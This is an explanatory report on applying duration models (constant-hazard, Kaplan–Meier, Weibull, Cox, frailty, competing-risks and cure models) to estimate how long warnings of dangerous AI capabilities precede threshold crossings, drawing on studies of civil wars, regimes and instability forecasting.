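# Estimating warning lead times before dangerous AI capabilities with duration models

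## What a warning lead time is and how a duration model estimates it

Developers of large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. One purpose of the tests is to warn the developer that a model is getting close to a dangerous ability while there is still time to tighten security, train the model to refuse certain requests and set up monitoring. The warning lead time is the time between this warning and the arrival of the dangerous ability. Whether it is long enough depends on the response time, which is how long the developer needs to put the safeguards in place. For example, a lead time of four months is too short if the safeguards take six months.

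Duration models are statistical models of how long something lasts before an event ends it. The field is called survival analysis in medicine, reliability analysis in engineering and event history analysis in sociology, and political scientists have used its methods for decades to study how long wars, peace and regimes last. Nobody appears to have published a duration model of the gap between AI warning signs and dangerous capabilities, so anyone who wants such an estimate has to build the model themselves.

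### Indicators, thresholds and lead times

An indicator is an observable result that developers or regulators take as a sign that a dangerous capability is approaching. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a safety report on a web research agent, gave one on 25 February 2025. It said that several biology evaluations put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that the company expected them to get there "in the near future". In those evaluations, the agent's best score on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments was 62%, above the average human baseline, but it reached only 28% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, where the median expert scored 42%. Outside experts who tried the agent thought that it would not yet fully enable the average novice.

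A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says severe harm becomes possible without further safeguards. OpenAI calls its biology threshold "High", and a model meets it if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated the launch as High, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

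The lead time is the time from the appearance of the indicator to the crossing of the capability threshold. From 25 February to 17 July is 142 days, or about 4.7 months. This figure is uncertain because it uses the date of OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent High, and the real crossing may have come on another date. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way and chose the rating as a precaution. The threshold also changed slightly, from "known biological threats" in the February warning to "severe biological harm" in the July definition, which came after OpenAI had revised its rules.

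Some developers set an alert threshold below a capability threshold, so that a model should reach it first. Google DeepMind (2024) proposed "early warning evaluations" and promised to run them often enough to have notice before a model crossed a threshold. One capability threshold in the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is Cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. The alert threshold for that level is meant to flag that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls the margin a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate.

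An alert threshold fixes a gap in capability between the alert and the dangerous level, such as a number of points on a test. The lead time is the number of months it takes to close that gap. It depends on the pace of progress, which no developer controls completely or knows in advance.

### Why the average of finished cases misleads

A lead time is a waiting time, and at any moment some of the waits are still going on. In *Event History Modeling*, a textbook for social scientists, Box-Steffensmeier and Jones explain how to record such data. Each observed period of waiting is called a spell. It runs from a starting point until the event happens or observation stops. They note that the starting point has to be chosen on theoretical grounds, because statistics cannot settle it. For an AI warning, it could be the day a model first produced the worrying score, the day somebody noticed, or the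 day the company told the public. (The 142 days above are counted from publication; the tests came earlier.) Time in every spell is then counted from zero at the chosen starting point, whatever the calendar date.

In this invented example, a regulator has followed six indicators. Four spells ended in a threshold crossing, after 2, 3, 5 and 6 months. The other two are still open after 6 and 8 months.

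Averaging only the four finished spells gives (2 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4 months, which is biased downward because short spells are the most likely to have finished. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. If lead times really averaged 7.5 months, with crossings equally likely at every moment of the wait, and the regulator watched each spell for at most eight months, the finished spells would average about 3.3 months. Treating the two open spells as if they ended on the last day of observation gives 30 / 6 = 5 months, which is still too low because both waits are longer than the recorded figures.

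Statisticians call such incomplete spells censored. A spell is right-censored if its event had not happened when observation ended, as with the two open spells in the example. It is left-censored if the event had already happened by the first observation, so observers know only an upper limit on the wait. It is interval-censored if they know only that the event happened between two observations.

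Box-Steffensmeier and Jones show how easy it is to miss right-censoring. In a data set of military interventions, El Salvador's intervention in Honduras has a recorded duration of 657 days, and Malawi's in Mozambique has a similar one of 631 days. The Honduran intervention ended on day 657, but the Mozambican one was still going on when the data stopped at the end of 1988 and could have lasted for years more.

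OpenAI's biology warning is an example of interval-censoring. In April 2025, about seven weeks after the warning, the company released two newer models, and according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, neither reached High in any category. If the ratings are right, the crossing happened between week 7 and week 20 of the spell. Recording it as "142 days" assumes the crossing happened on the latest possible date, a practice that introduces errors when tests are far apart.

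### Hazard and survival

Duration models describe a waiting time T with two functions. One is the survival function S(t), the probability that the wait lasts longer than t. It starts at 1 and never increases. If t is measured in months, S(3) is the probability that a regulator has more than three months of warning.

The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among spells in which it has not happened yet. Formally, it is the probability that a spell that has lasted until t ends in the next short interval Δ, divided by Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero. A hazard of 0.1 per month means that roughly one in ten of the spells still open will end in the coming month. The hazard in month 12 can be high even when few spells end that month, because few may have lasted that long.

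Each function determines the other. In a short interval Δ, the share of spells that end is the share still open multiplied by the hazard and by Δ, so S falls at the rate h(t) × S(t). Solving that equation from S(0) = 1 gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The integral is the cumulative hazard H(t), and taking logarithms gives H(t) = −log S(t). Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that an analyst can therefore start from whichever function is easier to model. This is usually the hazard, because people have some idea of whether a risk should rise, fall or stay level as a wait goes on.

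### The constant-hazard model

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is a constant λ. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, with S(t) = exp(−λt), a mean of 1/λ and a median of 0.693/λ.

Censored spells enter the estimate without any trick. A spell that ended at time t contributes the probability of lasting until t and then ending, which is λ exp(−λt). A spell still open at t contributes only the probability of lasting that long, exp(−λt). Multiplying the six contributions gives λ⁴ exp(−30λ), where 4 is the number of events and 30 is the exposure, meaning the total time, in months, that all six spells were under observation while the event could still happen (2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 8). The value of λ that makes this product largest is the number of events divided by the exposure:

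λ = 4 / 30 = 0.133 per month, for a mean lead time of 30 / 4 = 7.5 months.

The same six indicators give an estimate of 4 months if we leave out the open spells and 7.5 months if we include them. Neither figure is precise. With only four events, the usual approximation gives the 7.5-month estimate a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 to 20 months.

The mean can also be falsely reassuring. With a constant hazard of 0.133, a third of lead times are shorter than three months and one in eight is shorter than one month. A constant hazard also makes the model memoryless: after six months without a crossing, the expected further wait is still 7.5 months, the same as on the first day. This assumption fits radioactive decay better than it fits AI development if models improve steadily toward a threshold, because six months of progress should then have brought the crossing closer.

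### The Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark and colleagues explain with data from cancer trials, estimates S(t) without assuming a shape for the hazard. At each event, it calculates the fraction of open spells that continue past that event, then multiplies these fractions together up to time t. A spell that is still open when observation ends counts as at risk until then, and its removal does not lower the curve.

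At month 2 all six spells are at risk and one ends, so the survival curve falls to 5/6 = 0.83. At month 3 one of the remaining five ends, and the curve falls to 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.67. At month 5 one of four ends, which brings it to 0.50. At month 6 three spells are at risk: one ends, one stops being observed that same month, and one runs to month 8. The curve falls to 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33 and stays there.

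| Month | Spells at risk | Events | Fraction surviving the step | Kaplan–Meier S(t) | Constant-hazard S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The median lead time is the first time at which the curve reaches one half, here 5 months, which is close to the constant-hazard model's median of 5.2 months. The Kaplan–Meier curve gives no mean, because it never reaches zero, and no estimates beyond month 8, where the data stop. It equals exactly 1 before month 2 because none of the six spells was shorter than two months, which does not mean shorter lead times are impossible.

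Clark and colleagues stress that the method also requires uninformative censoring, meaning that a spell that drops out of observation must be as likely to end soon afterwards as the spells that remain. If a developer stopped publishing test results just when they became alarming, this condition would fail and the curve would overstate how long spells last.

### Hazards that rise or fall

The Weibull model lets the hazard change steadily with the length of the wait. It adds a shape parameter k to the rate λ:

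h(t) = λk(λt)^(k−1), and S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k).

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. With k above 1 the hazard rises over time, and with k below 1 it falls. The assumption is that the hazard moves in one direction for the whole spell, along a curve of this form. Clark and colleagues give leukaemia patients as an example of a rising hazard and patients recovering from surgery as one of a falling hazard, since the danger is greatest right after the operation.

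The hazard could plausibly rise or fall with time since an AI warning. Steady progress from an alert threshold toward a capability threshold would make a crossing unlikely at first and more likely over time, so k would be above 1. A falling hazard could come from pooling good indicators with bad ones. Warnings from good indicators are soon followed by crossings and leave the data set, while warnings from bad ones remain, so the pooled hazard declines even if each indicator's hazard is constant.

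Fitting a Weibull model to the six invented spells gives k of about 2, which means the hazard rises over time, and a mean lead time of 5.9 months instead of the 7.5 months under a constant hazard. The evidence for the extra parameter is weak (a likelihood-ratio test against k = 1 gives a p-value of about 0.17), and four events are too few to tell which model is right. The choice still makes a large difference to the estimated share of very short lead times, which a regulator would care about most. Under the constant-hazard model, 12% of lead times are shorter than one month, compared with 2% under the fitted Weibull model.

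Both models also assume that S(t) eventually falls to zero, which means that every indicator eventually leads to a threshold crossing. But some real indicators are false alarms, meaning that no crossing follows within the stated period. The flat stretch of the Kaplan–Meier curve at one third is equally consistent with two slow spells and two that would never end.

### Adding covariates: the Cox model

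Lead times will differ for reasons that someone can measure. A developer that trains its next model with ten times the computing power may cross a threshold sooner than one that makes small updates. Measured factors of this kind are covariates, and the standard way to include them is the proportional hazards model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, write it as

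h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ).

Here x₁ to xₚ are the covariates, and the coefficients b₁ to bₚ measure their effects. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard when all the covariates are zero, and it may have any shape. The model assumes that each covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor, exp(b), called the hazard ratio, throughout the wait. The hazard curves of two groups can then rise and fall together but never intersect. The assumption would fail if, say, extra computing power sped up crossings in the first few months but made no difference to spells that lasted longer.

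The model does not need a specified shape for h₀(t) because it uses only the order of events. At month 5 in the example, four spells were at risk and one of them ended. The model calculates the probability, given the covariates, that this spell was the one that ended rather than one of the other three. The baseline hazard cancels out of that probability.

A covariate with a hazard ratio of 2 would double the hazard, but it would not necessarily halve the lead time. The chance of a lead time longer than five months would fall from 0.50 to 0.50², or 0.25. The mean lead time would halve only if the hazard were constant. With a Weibull shape of 2, the typical lead time would be divided by the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

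Box-Steffensmeier and Jones argue that the Cox model is preferable in most applied settings because researchers seldom know the true shape of the hazard. Their readers mostly want to learn whether some factor lengthens or shortens a spell, but a developer with a fresh warning wants an estimate in months. A model with a fully specified hazard, such as the Weibull, suits that purpose better because, as Bradburn and colleagues observe, it easily produces predicted survival times and a Cox model does not. However, someone has to choose the hazard's shape and check it against the data. All of these models also treat spells as independent of one another, which is doubtful when the indicators come from a handful of companies that train similar AI models on similar hardware.

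### Hazards within a task

Survival analysis is also used in AI research to study an agent's attempt at a single task, which is easy to confuse with estimating lead times. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) treated the agent's failure as the event and measured the hazard over the length of the task, defined by how long a human would need for it, "not in clock time". Ord first proposed that this hazard is constant, but abandoned that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Hamilton (2026) had fitted Weibull curves with k below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot by themselves show whether the hazard within a task rises or falls. These findings don't bear on lead times, because an agent's half-life of one hour describes the tasks it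 can finish today, while the calendar time until some later model crosses a threshold has its own hazard.

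## Studies of how long wars, peace and regimes last

Political scientists and economists have used duration models to study how long wars, peace and regimes last. These periods resemble warning lead times more closely than an agent's attempt at a task does, because they run in calendar time and end in events that are rare and hard to date. Much of this work is about civil war. The event being modelled is the end of the war, so researchers call the rate at which ongoing wars end the "hazard of peace", and a higher hazard means shorter wars.

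### How long civil wars last

In *On the Duration of Civil War*, Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2001) studied 52 large civil wars from 1960 to 1999. The average war lasted just over seven years, the shortest one month and the longest more than 30 years. In their model, the hazard is constant within each phase of a war but can differ between phases, the first of which covers the first two years. Without covariates, the estimated hazard for each phase is the number of events divided by the exposure in that phase, which is the same calculation the constant-hazard model uses for the whole spell. Covariates multiply the hazard, as in the Cox model.

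The hazard of peace was U-shaped. Wars were relatively likely to end in their first two years, least likely in the third and fourth, and gradually more likely after that. By the sixth year the hazard was about the same as in the first.

A later handbook chapter, Collier and Hoeffler's *Civil War* (2006), instead described the hazard of peace as typically "rather flat", drawing on work by the political scientist Barbara Walter. The shape of the hazard bears on why wars go on. If both sides start fighting because they overestimate their own strength, experience should correct them and the hazard should rise steadily, which neither description shows. Several decades of data have not settled whether wars become more likely to end the longer they last. A developer with an open warning has a similar question, which is whether each month without a crossing makes one more likely in the next month.

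The covariates had large estimated effects:

| Comparison | Hazard of peace | Expected length of war |
|---|---|---|
| Male secondary school enrolment 10 percentage points higher | 42% higher | 18% shorter |
| Civil war in a neighbouring country | 47% lower | 41% longer |
| Forest on 31% of the country instead of none | 58% lower | about 66% longer |
| A very uniform or very fragmented society instead of a few large ethnic groups | about 8 times as high | 77% shorter |
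| War began before 1980 instead of later | about 8 times as high | about 70% shorter |

Because the hazard changes over the course of a war and differs between countries, the third column is not the inverse of the second. If the hazard were constant, a 42% rise in it would shorten the average war by 30%, not 18%.

The 1980 result should worry anyone who forecasts from past spells. If it is even roughly right, a forecaster who relied on the wars of the 1960s and 1970s would have expected the next ones to end far too soon. Collier and colleagues tested whether their other covariates could explain the change and found that none did. The size of the change is uncertain, however. The plain averages were 78 months for wars that began before 1980 and 105 months for wars that began in the 1980s, a much smaller gap than the model's. The second average is too low because a fifth of those wars were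 still going on at the end of 1999, but Collier and colleagues also warn that the model's estimate has a large confidence interval.

The paper also compared what prolongs civil wars with what starts them. The variables in the same research group's earlier model of how civil wars begin explained how long the wars lasted "remarkably badly". Only war in a neighbouring country, secondary schooling and population mattered for both. Exports of primary commodities and mountainous terrain, for example, made a war more likely to start but had no detectable effect on its length. Similarly, a factor that predicts which AI models will produce a worrying test result may not predict how soon the dangerous capability follows.

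The journal version, Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), covers 1960 to 2000 and adds conditions that change during a war. Wars lasted longer in countries with low income, high inequality and moderate ethnic division. They ended sooner when the prices of the country's commodity exports fell or when a foreign army intervened on the rebels' side. As in the earlier version, the chances of peace were much lower in the 1980s and 1990s than before.

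Inequality had no significant effect on the length of wars in the 2001 version, but was one of the main factors that lengthened them in the 2004 version. The authors and the question were the same and the period was nearly the same, so the result must have depended on choices about data and specification. This is not surprising with so few wars, since the main model in the 2001 paper estimates 19 parameters from 52 observations.

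### Effects that change during a spell

The Cox model's fixed hazard ratios are often doubtful for wars, since something that helps end a war in its first year may well be irrelevant in its tenth. Box-Steffensmeier, Dan Reiter and Christopher Zorn wrote an article about this problem, called nonproportional hazards, for scholars of international relations in 2003. The usual remedy is to let the effect of a covariate x depend on time:

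h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(bx + cx log t).

The hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in x is exp(b) × t^c. If c is zero, the ratio is constant and this is the ordinary Cox model. If b is positive and c is negative, the covariate raises the hazard at first, but the effect fades.

Collier and colleagues tested whether the effect of each significant covariate changed as a war went on, and found that only the effect of schooling did. Countries with higher secondary school enrolment at the start of a war had shorter wars, but this effect faded as the war continued. They suggest that educated people are the most likely to emigrate during a long war, which removes their influence for peace. A single hazard ratio for schooling would therefore understate its effect early in a war and overstate it later.

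The correction is easy to get wrong. In the formula, t is the time elapsed so far in the spell, so the term cx log t has to change as the spell goes on. An analyst who uses the spell's final length instead is including the outcome among the variables meant to explain it.

For AI thresholds, computing power is the obvious candidate. Suppose that one month after a warning, a large new training cluster triples the hazard of a crossing, and that c is −0.6. By month six the hazard ratio has fallen to about 1, presumably because the developer has finished the model the cluster was built for. A regulator who kept using the factor of 3 would overestimate the hazard for a warning that had been open for six months.

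### Repeated events and hidden shared risk

Unlike death in a cancer trial, conflict between two countries can happen more than once. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn (2002), in *Duration Models for Repeated Events*, estimated that at least half of the international disputes since the Second World War were between states that had already had one. Treating these disputes as independent overstates how much information the data contain, which makes the results look more precise than they are. It also forces each covariate to have the same effect on a pair of states' fifth conflict as on their first.

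The model they recommend for most political events puts a pair of states at risk of its kth conflict only once it has had k − 1 of them. Each conflict number has its own baseline hazard:

hₖ(t) = h₀ₖ(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ),

where t is the time since the previous conflict, so the clock restarts after each one. The standard errors allow for the fact that conflicts within a pair resemble each other. A rival model puts every pair at risk of its fifth conflict from the first day, even before it has had any. That can make sense for bladder tumours, several of which may develop at once, but hardly for a sequence of wars.

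Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn applied several of these models to data on 827 pairs of states from 1950 to 1985, with 405 conflicts. The data had supported the "democratic peace", the view that democracies rarely fight one another. In a model that ignored the order of conflicts, a one-unit rise in a pair's democracy score cut the hazard of conflict by 36%. The effect disappeared in the model that restarts the clock after each conflict.

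Separate estimates for each conflict number showed that the peaceful effect of democracy came almost entirely from first conflicts. The democracy coefficient was −0.42 for first conflicts and −0.14 for second ones, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fifth and later conflicts it was positive, at 0.93, though there were only 17 of those. A simpler fix, adding the number of earlier conflicts to the model as a covariate, did not reveal these differences. It estimated that each earlier conflict raised the hazard of another by 36%, but it still gave democracy one large effect for all conflicts.

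Developers also face repeated events, because their rules often set thresholds at several levels of the same capability and one company can issue many warnings. The wait for a second-level threshold should start only after the first-level crossing and should have its own baseline hazard. Lead times before first crossings may predict this wait poorly, since a developer may train and test its models differently after its first crossing.

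Repeated spells can also resemble each other because of something nobody has measured. A country may have an unusually weak army, which would make all its civil wars long. Frailty models represent this with a hidden multiplier:

hᵢⱼ(t) = uᵢ × h₀(t) × exp(bxᵢⱼ).

Here i is the country and j is one of its wars. All of country i's wars share the frailty uᵢ, and the analyst assumes that the countries' frailties come from a common probability distribution.

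Leaving frailty out can distort the shape of the hazard, for example when good and bad indicators are pooled. Suppose half of all AI indicators have a constant hazard of 0.3 per month and the other half 0.05. The pooled hazard falls from 0.175 at the start to 0.096 after six months and 0.062 after a year, although no indicator's own hazard has changed.

Collier and colleagues' model of civil wars allowed for two hidden types of country, estimated at 69% and 31% of the total, with hazards of peace that differed by a factor of about 23. Without the hidden types, the hazard in the last phase of a long war was 16% lower than in the first two years, but with them it was more than five times as high. Whether long wars appeared close to ending therefore depended on an assumption about unobserved differences between countries.

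Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn are wary of frailty models for a related reason. Analysts usually can't tell from theory or data which distribution to assume for the frailties, and the estimates can be very sensitive to that choice. The frailties must also be unrelated to the measured covariates, or the estimates can be badly biased.

In a model of AI lead times, each developer would have a frailty term representing its unpublished methods and unreported computing power, so its lead times would tend to be all short or all long. But developers also share suppliers and read the same research, so part of the hidden risk is common to all of them. Researchers cannot separate that common part from the baseline hazard using lead times from a single period.

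### Spells that can end in several ways

A war may end in victory, in a peace agreement or because the fighting dies down. According to Collier and Hoeffler, civil wars that end in a settlement are much more likely to restart than those that end in outright military victory. Governments also fall in different ways. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite Svolik's earlier finding that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence.

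A model with a single hazard mixes these endings together. A competing-risks model gives each possible ending j its own hazard hⱼ(t). The total hazard is their sum, and the survival function S(t) follows from the total in the usual way. The probability that a spell has ended in way j by time t is

Fⱼ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hⱼ(u) S(u) du.

A spell can end in way j at time u only if it hasn't already ended in any way. Fⱼ therefore depends on the hazards of every kind of ending, including the ones the analyst isn't interested in.

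The same covariate can contribute to opposite changes of regime. In a duration analysis by Aleman and Yang, transitions to democracy depended mainly on strong mobilisation by the opposition, but once a country had become democratic, mass political conflict endangered the new system. An analyst who recorded only that a regime had ended would see that unrest shortened the life of regimes, but would miss that it helped both to create democracies and to destroy them.

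Smith and Tasiran (2012), in *The onset of peace*, sorted 431 spells of armed conflict between 1946 and 2007 into five categories by how they ended, with 35 still ongoing when the period ended. They point out that nobody knows how a war will end while it is going on, and that the way it ends may depend on how long it has lasted. A forecaster therefore can't apply the average length of wars that end in a ceasefire to a current war, because it may not end in one.

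After an AI warning, the developer may cross the threshold, but it may first rewrite the threshold or abandon that line of models. If the hazard of a crossing is 0.10 per month and the hazard of a rewrite is 0.05 per month, the chance that the developer crosses the threshold within six months, before any rewrite, is 40%. Without rewrites it would be 45%, assuming that developers are not more likely to rewrite a threshold when they are about to cross it. A regulator worried about the capability itself needs the 45% figure, because a rewrite can leave the crossing unrecorded without making the model less dangerous. Abandoning the models, by contrast, may prevent the crossing.

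### Cases in which the event never happens

The assumption that every spell eventually ends is doubtful for democracies. Some have survived only because nothing has yet gone badly wrong, while others have become so secure that a return to authoritarian rule is practically impossible. Both kinds look the same in the data while they survive.

Split-population models, which medical statisticians call cure models, allow for both. If π is the share of cases that will never experience the event, the survival function is

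S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t),

where S₁(t) is the survival function of the remaining cases. The curve levels off at π instead of falling to zero. A finished spell must belong to the second group, so it contributes (1 − π) times the probability of ending at that time. An open spell could belong to either group and contributes S(t). Covariates can affect π and the hazard separately, so a factor may change whether the event ever happens without changing when.

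In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, Svolik (2008) used this idea to separate consolidated democracies from the rest. Economic development, the type of executive and the type of authoritarian past affected whether a democracy consolidated, but not when an unconsolidated one fell. That timing was associated with economic recessions. Models without this distinction underestimated the risk of early reversals and overestimated the risk of late ones.

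The counterpart for AI is an indicator that never leads to the threshold, perhaps because the test measures an ability that isn't needed for the harm. The mean lead time of 7.5 months for the six invented indicators rests on the assumption that there are no such false alarms. If a third of the indicators are false alarms, the best estimate for the genuine ones falls to 5.1 months. The six spells fit the assumption of no false alarms slightly better, but its likelihood is only 1.8 times as high, which is far too little to rule out the alternative.

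The choice between the two versions also changes how a regulator should interpret a long wait after a warning. Under the constant-hazard model, a warning that has been open for a year is as urgent as a new one. If instead a third of indicators are false alarms and the rest have a mean lead time of 5.1 months, the probability that a warning is false rises from 33% to 84% when it has been open for a year. The regulator could reasonably stand down some precautions only in the second case, and the data don't show which case applies.

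### From many wars to a few thresholds

Conflict researchers have far more spells to study than researchers of AI capability thresholds do. Smith and Tasiran's data contain 431 spells, and Fearon (2004) studied 128 civil wars since 1945, a quarter of which lasted two years or less. Threshold crossings by AI developers are few, and most of the developers' rules that define them are only a few years old.

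The standard error of the logarithm of an estimated constant hazard is about one divided by the square root of the number of events. If the 405 conflicts were independent, the average rate would be known to within about 10%. With four crossings, it is known only to within a factor of about 2.7 in either direction.

Estimating the effect of a covariate takes even more data. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether developers with the most computing power have twice the hazard of the others, and half of the crossings come from each group. The regulator would need about 65 crossings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The extensions described above need more than that, because each adds parameters. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn had 205 first conflicts but only 28 fourth conflicts, too few to say much about any covariate except whether the two states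 shared a border.

Covariates are also easier to obtain for wars than for AI. Researchers can look up a country's income, school enrolment and forest cover, usually for the year the war began, and others can check the figures. The factors most likely to shorten an AI lead time are the computing power, data and training methods that go into the next model, and developers keep much of this secret. If only the more cautious developers disclose these details, an estimate based on their disclosures would be misleading for the rest.

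Wars are not perfectly comparable either, and the definition of a war affects the measured durations. Collier and Hoeffler describe a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths in its first and third years but fewer in its second. A data set that requires 1,000 deaths every year records two short wars, while one with a lower limit may record one long war. A lower limit also adds many small, brief conflicts. Smith and Tasiran, whose data require only 25 battle deaths a year and include wars between states, report a median spell of 457 days and a mean of 1,415. But each of these data sets at least applies one rule to every country, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds, so a crossing at one company may not count as a crossing at another.

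Wars also began in different decades, so researchers could see that something had changed around 1980, even if they could not say what, whereas nearly all AI spells fall within the same few years. If a new training method suddenly shortened lead times across the industry, researchers would have few spells from before the change and hardly any from after it to compare. Dates are imprecise in both fields. Many war data sets give only the year in which a war ended, and a threshold crossing usually falls somewhere between two tests.

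There are too few spells to estimate a frailty distribution or a share of false alarms for AI thresholds from the data alone, but a developer can try several plausible values in the equations and see how much the answer changes. For example, if its safeguards take six months to put in place, a constant hazard for the six invented indicators gives a 55% chance that the lead time will be shorter than that, assuming no false alarms. If a third of warnings are false alarms, the chance is 69% for a genuine warning and 46% for a new warning that may or may not be genuine.

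## How well such models have predicted conflict in advance

A model that explains past conflicts well can still forecast badly, because some of the patterns it fits may be due to chance. Researchers usually check for this with an out-of-sample test, in which they estimate the model on some cases and compare its predictions for other cases with what happened. Political scientists have tested forecasts of civil wars, coups and the length of conflicts this way. Their results are the best available guide to how well a duration model of AI warnings might perform.

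### A two-year warning of instability

In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, published *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Their model estimates whether a stable country will become unstable two years later. Instability here means the onset of civil war, a sudden shift away from democracy, state collapse or genocide. The chance that instability begins in a given year, among countries where none is under way, is a hazard measured in yearly steps, although the model is not a duration model in form.

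The model uses only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Other things equal, partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions had about 37 times the odds of instability of full autocracies.

The researchers counted 141 onsets in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or 1.9%. Because onsets are rare, they used a case-control design, which medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. They compared each of the 117 onsets that had usable data with three randomly chosen stable countries from the same region and year. For an African onset in 1969, for example, they compared that country's 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971.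 The model classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases correctly.

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst using this model would have predicted the onset of instability from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked all the countries that had no ongoing instability, and counted the top fifth as predicted to have an onset.

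| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| In the top fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the top fifth | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%, and classified 81% of the stable country-years correctly. The test was only partly out of sample, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model caught three of the four new onsets.

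The model was 75% accurate with data from four years before the onset and only slightly more accurate with data from one year before. This suggests that it is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when their crises will begin, since regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly. A regulator could use an AI indicator of this kind to identify which developers are likely to cross a threshold, but not to determine whether they will do so in three months or three years.

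### Why most of the alarms were false

In the 1995–2004 test, 18 of the model's 251 alarms (7%) were correct, which is about 13 false alarms for each correct one. The model correctly classified over 80% of both onsets and stable country-years. But stable country-years outnumbered onsets by 58 to 1, so the 19% of them that the model misclassified produced most of the alarms.

If p is the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happens), s is the share of events that the model catches and f is the share of non-events for which it gives an alarm, then

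share of alarms that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

With s at 86% and f at 19%, as in this test, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 25%, as in the case-control samples | 60% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1.7%, as in the 1995–2004 test | 7% |
| 0.17% | 0.8% |

For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1.7%, the model's false alarm rate would have to fall from 19% to 1.5% of stable country-years. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because a forecaster who always predicted stability would have been right in 98% of all country-years, compared with 81% for the model.

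The alarms were still informative. Instability followed in 7% of the country-years with an alarm and 0.3% of those without one, a 24-fold difference. A small precaution can be worthwhile at a 7% risk if the harm is large enough.

Some of the apparent false alarms were also followed by instability later. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the length of the forecast period, and choosing that period afterwards can make almost any warning look good. A regulator judging AI indicators should set the period at the time the warning is issued.

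Nobody knows the base rate for AI thresholds, and it may be much higher than for civil wars. Under the constant hazard estimated from the six invented indicators, 55% of warnings are followed by a crossing within six months. At that base rate, about 85% of the alarms from a second test as accurate as the instability model would be correct. But if a developer ran the same test on every minor update of every model, few updates would cross a threshold, so most alarms would be false.

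### Correcting the probabilities

Case-control sampling creates a second problem with the base rate. Onsets made up a quarter of the cases in Goldstone and colleagues' samples but 1.9% worldwide, so probabilities taken directly from the samples are far too high. In the tenth of the sample with the highest estimated risk, instability followed 87% of country-years.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain how to correct for this. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If ȳ is the share of events in the sample and τ is their share in the population, the analyst subtracts

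ln[(ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) × ((1 − τ) / τ)]

from the model's constant term. This divides everyone's odds by the same number. With ȳ at 25% and τ at 1.9%, the number is about 17. The odds for the riskiest tenth fall from 6.7 to 0.39, and the 87% becomes 28% (ignoring the matching by region and year). King and Zeng had also evaluated the Task Force's earlier forecasts, in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001), and criticised its use of case-control samples. Goldstone and colleagues adjusted for the sampling before they ranked countries.

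King and Zeng's other correction is for small numbers of events, because logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events even when the sample is random. With no covariates, the estimated log odds are too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of events. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, points out that the problem comes from having few events, not from rarity itself. At the same 2% rate, 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem but 2,000 events in 100,000 cases are not.

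These corrections would not make a forecast of AI thresholds reliable. With four crossings, correcting the small-sample bias removes an error of about 0.125 but leaves a standard error of about 0.5. Dividing all the odds by one number also leaves their ranking unchanged, so a regulator who puts the top fifth on alert would get the same false alarms with or without the correction.

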